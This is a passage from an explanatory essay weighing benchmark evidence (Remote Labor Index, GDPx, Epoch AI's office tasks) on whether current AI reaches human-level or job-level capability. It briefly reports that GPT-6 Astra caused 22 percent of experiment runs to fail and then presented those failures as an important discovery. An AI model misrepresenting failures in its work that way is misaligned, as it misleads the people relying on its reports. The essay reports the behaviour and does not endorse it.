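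That case also shows why objective scoring is difficult here. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.25 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its acceptance rates weren't a reliable measure of how good they were. Human judges know more about what a client would accept, but an objective test is supposed to avoid relying on impressions like theirs.

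The Remote Labor Index measures AI against a committee of specialists, which suits the working definition, so low scores don't show that AI is worse than a typical person. The projects came from 358 freelancers, and hardly anyone could design a ring, arrange a song and draw up a floor plan to a professional standard.

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, a quarter of the average freelancer's price. If every attempt used the full amount and 15.8 percent succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the freelancer charged. The real figure would be lower, because many attempts stayed under the limit and a client could learn which jobs to give to AI, but checking all the failures would add to the cost.

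Neither benchmark represents work as a whole. Both leave out physical jobs and give the AI one set of instructions with everything it needs, whereas real clients change their minds and real offices are full of irrelevant files. The Remote Labor Index also includes only work that judges can assess by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham think that even perfect scores would mean people delegated more tasks to AI, not that whole jobs disappeared.

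There is also no agreement about which jobs to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say fields should not be chosen by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and AI research. This selection makes sense for tracking where the most expensive models are worth paying for, and it could also help spot the start of AI-driven growth. But a claim about human-level capability across the economy requires testing more ordinary industries too.

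Epoch AI came closer to testing a real job by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Every result would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that the newer models still didn't meet the standard for employees, although they lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

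These results are probably the best evidence that test scores overstate how much useful work AI can do. However, they come from one small organisation, and the list of tasks has the same bias as other tests built from tasks that machines fail. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now uses AI for part of that work. If it keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, the list will continue to consist of tasks that AI fails.

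### Whether current AI is already human-level

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) write that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assume that people have general intelligence and think Turing would have accepted today's systems as intelligent too. They argue that AI can do many of the clever things people do and that the best systems aren't limited to one kind of problem. Because human intelligence comes in degrees, they think a weakness needn't disqualify a machine any more than it disqualifies a person. They also accuse sceptics of always predicting that AI will fail at tasks just beyond its latest achievement.

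*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a personal website, objects that Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence and artificial general intelligence as the same. The difference matters for the working definition because a person who had never held a job could still have general intelligence, while a machine that couldn't do a job would be no use for economic growth.

Marcus, Seth and other sceptics reply that AI with gaps in common sense and real-world action isn't human-level. Marcus requires competence that is flexible and reliable. Nguyen cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that current systems aren't even as smart as a household cat because they can't plan or reason well and don't understand the world. Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher, believes that language models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Nguyen suggests that people who disagree like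 this are talking about different parts of intelligence, and that the argument would be clearer with a separate word for each.

Some of the sceptics' evidence is out of date. It is hard to argue that AI can't plan or reason when it has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median successful player. Their point about common sense is also weaker than it was, though the best models still give inconsistent answers to some easy questions about pictures. Their point about action has held up better, as the freelance projects show, and none of these tests involves working with physical objects.

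In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes a position in between, saying that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, defined as "an AI as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most complete jobs. Even so, Mollick finds that the model is well behind people in some areas, and says these weaknesses are harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors.

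The difference between well-defined and open-ended tasks explains much of this pattern. A proof is either valid or not, and a game in ARC-AGI-3 has a definite goal even if the player has to discover it. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers think AI can now work through open mathematical problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them. Nobody can formalise what makes an advertisement for a tree surgeon persuasive. Hong and colleagues found the same division in their office, where AI did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement.

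Chen and colleagues therefore have a good case if "human-level" means having general intelligence in roughly the sense that people do. Their case is much weaker if it means being able to take over production and research, because much of that work is open-ended or physical. Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that AI is quickly closing the gap with professionals in open-ended computer work, but in July the best system still fell short of the professional on about five projects out of six.
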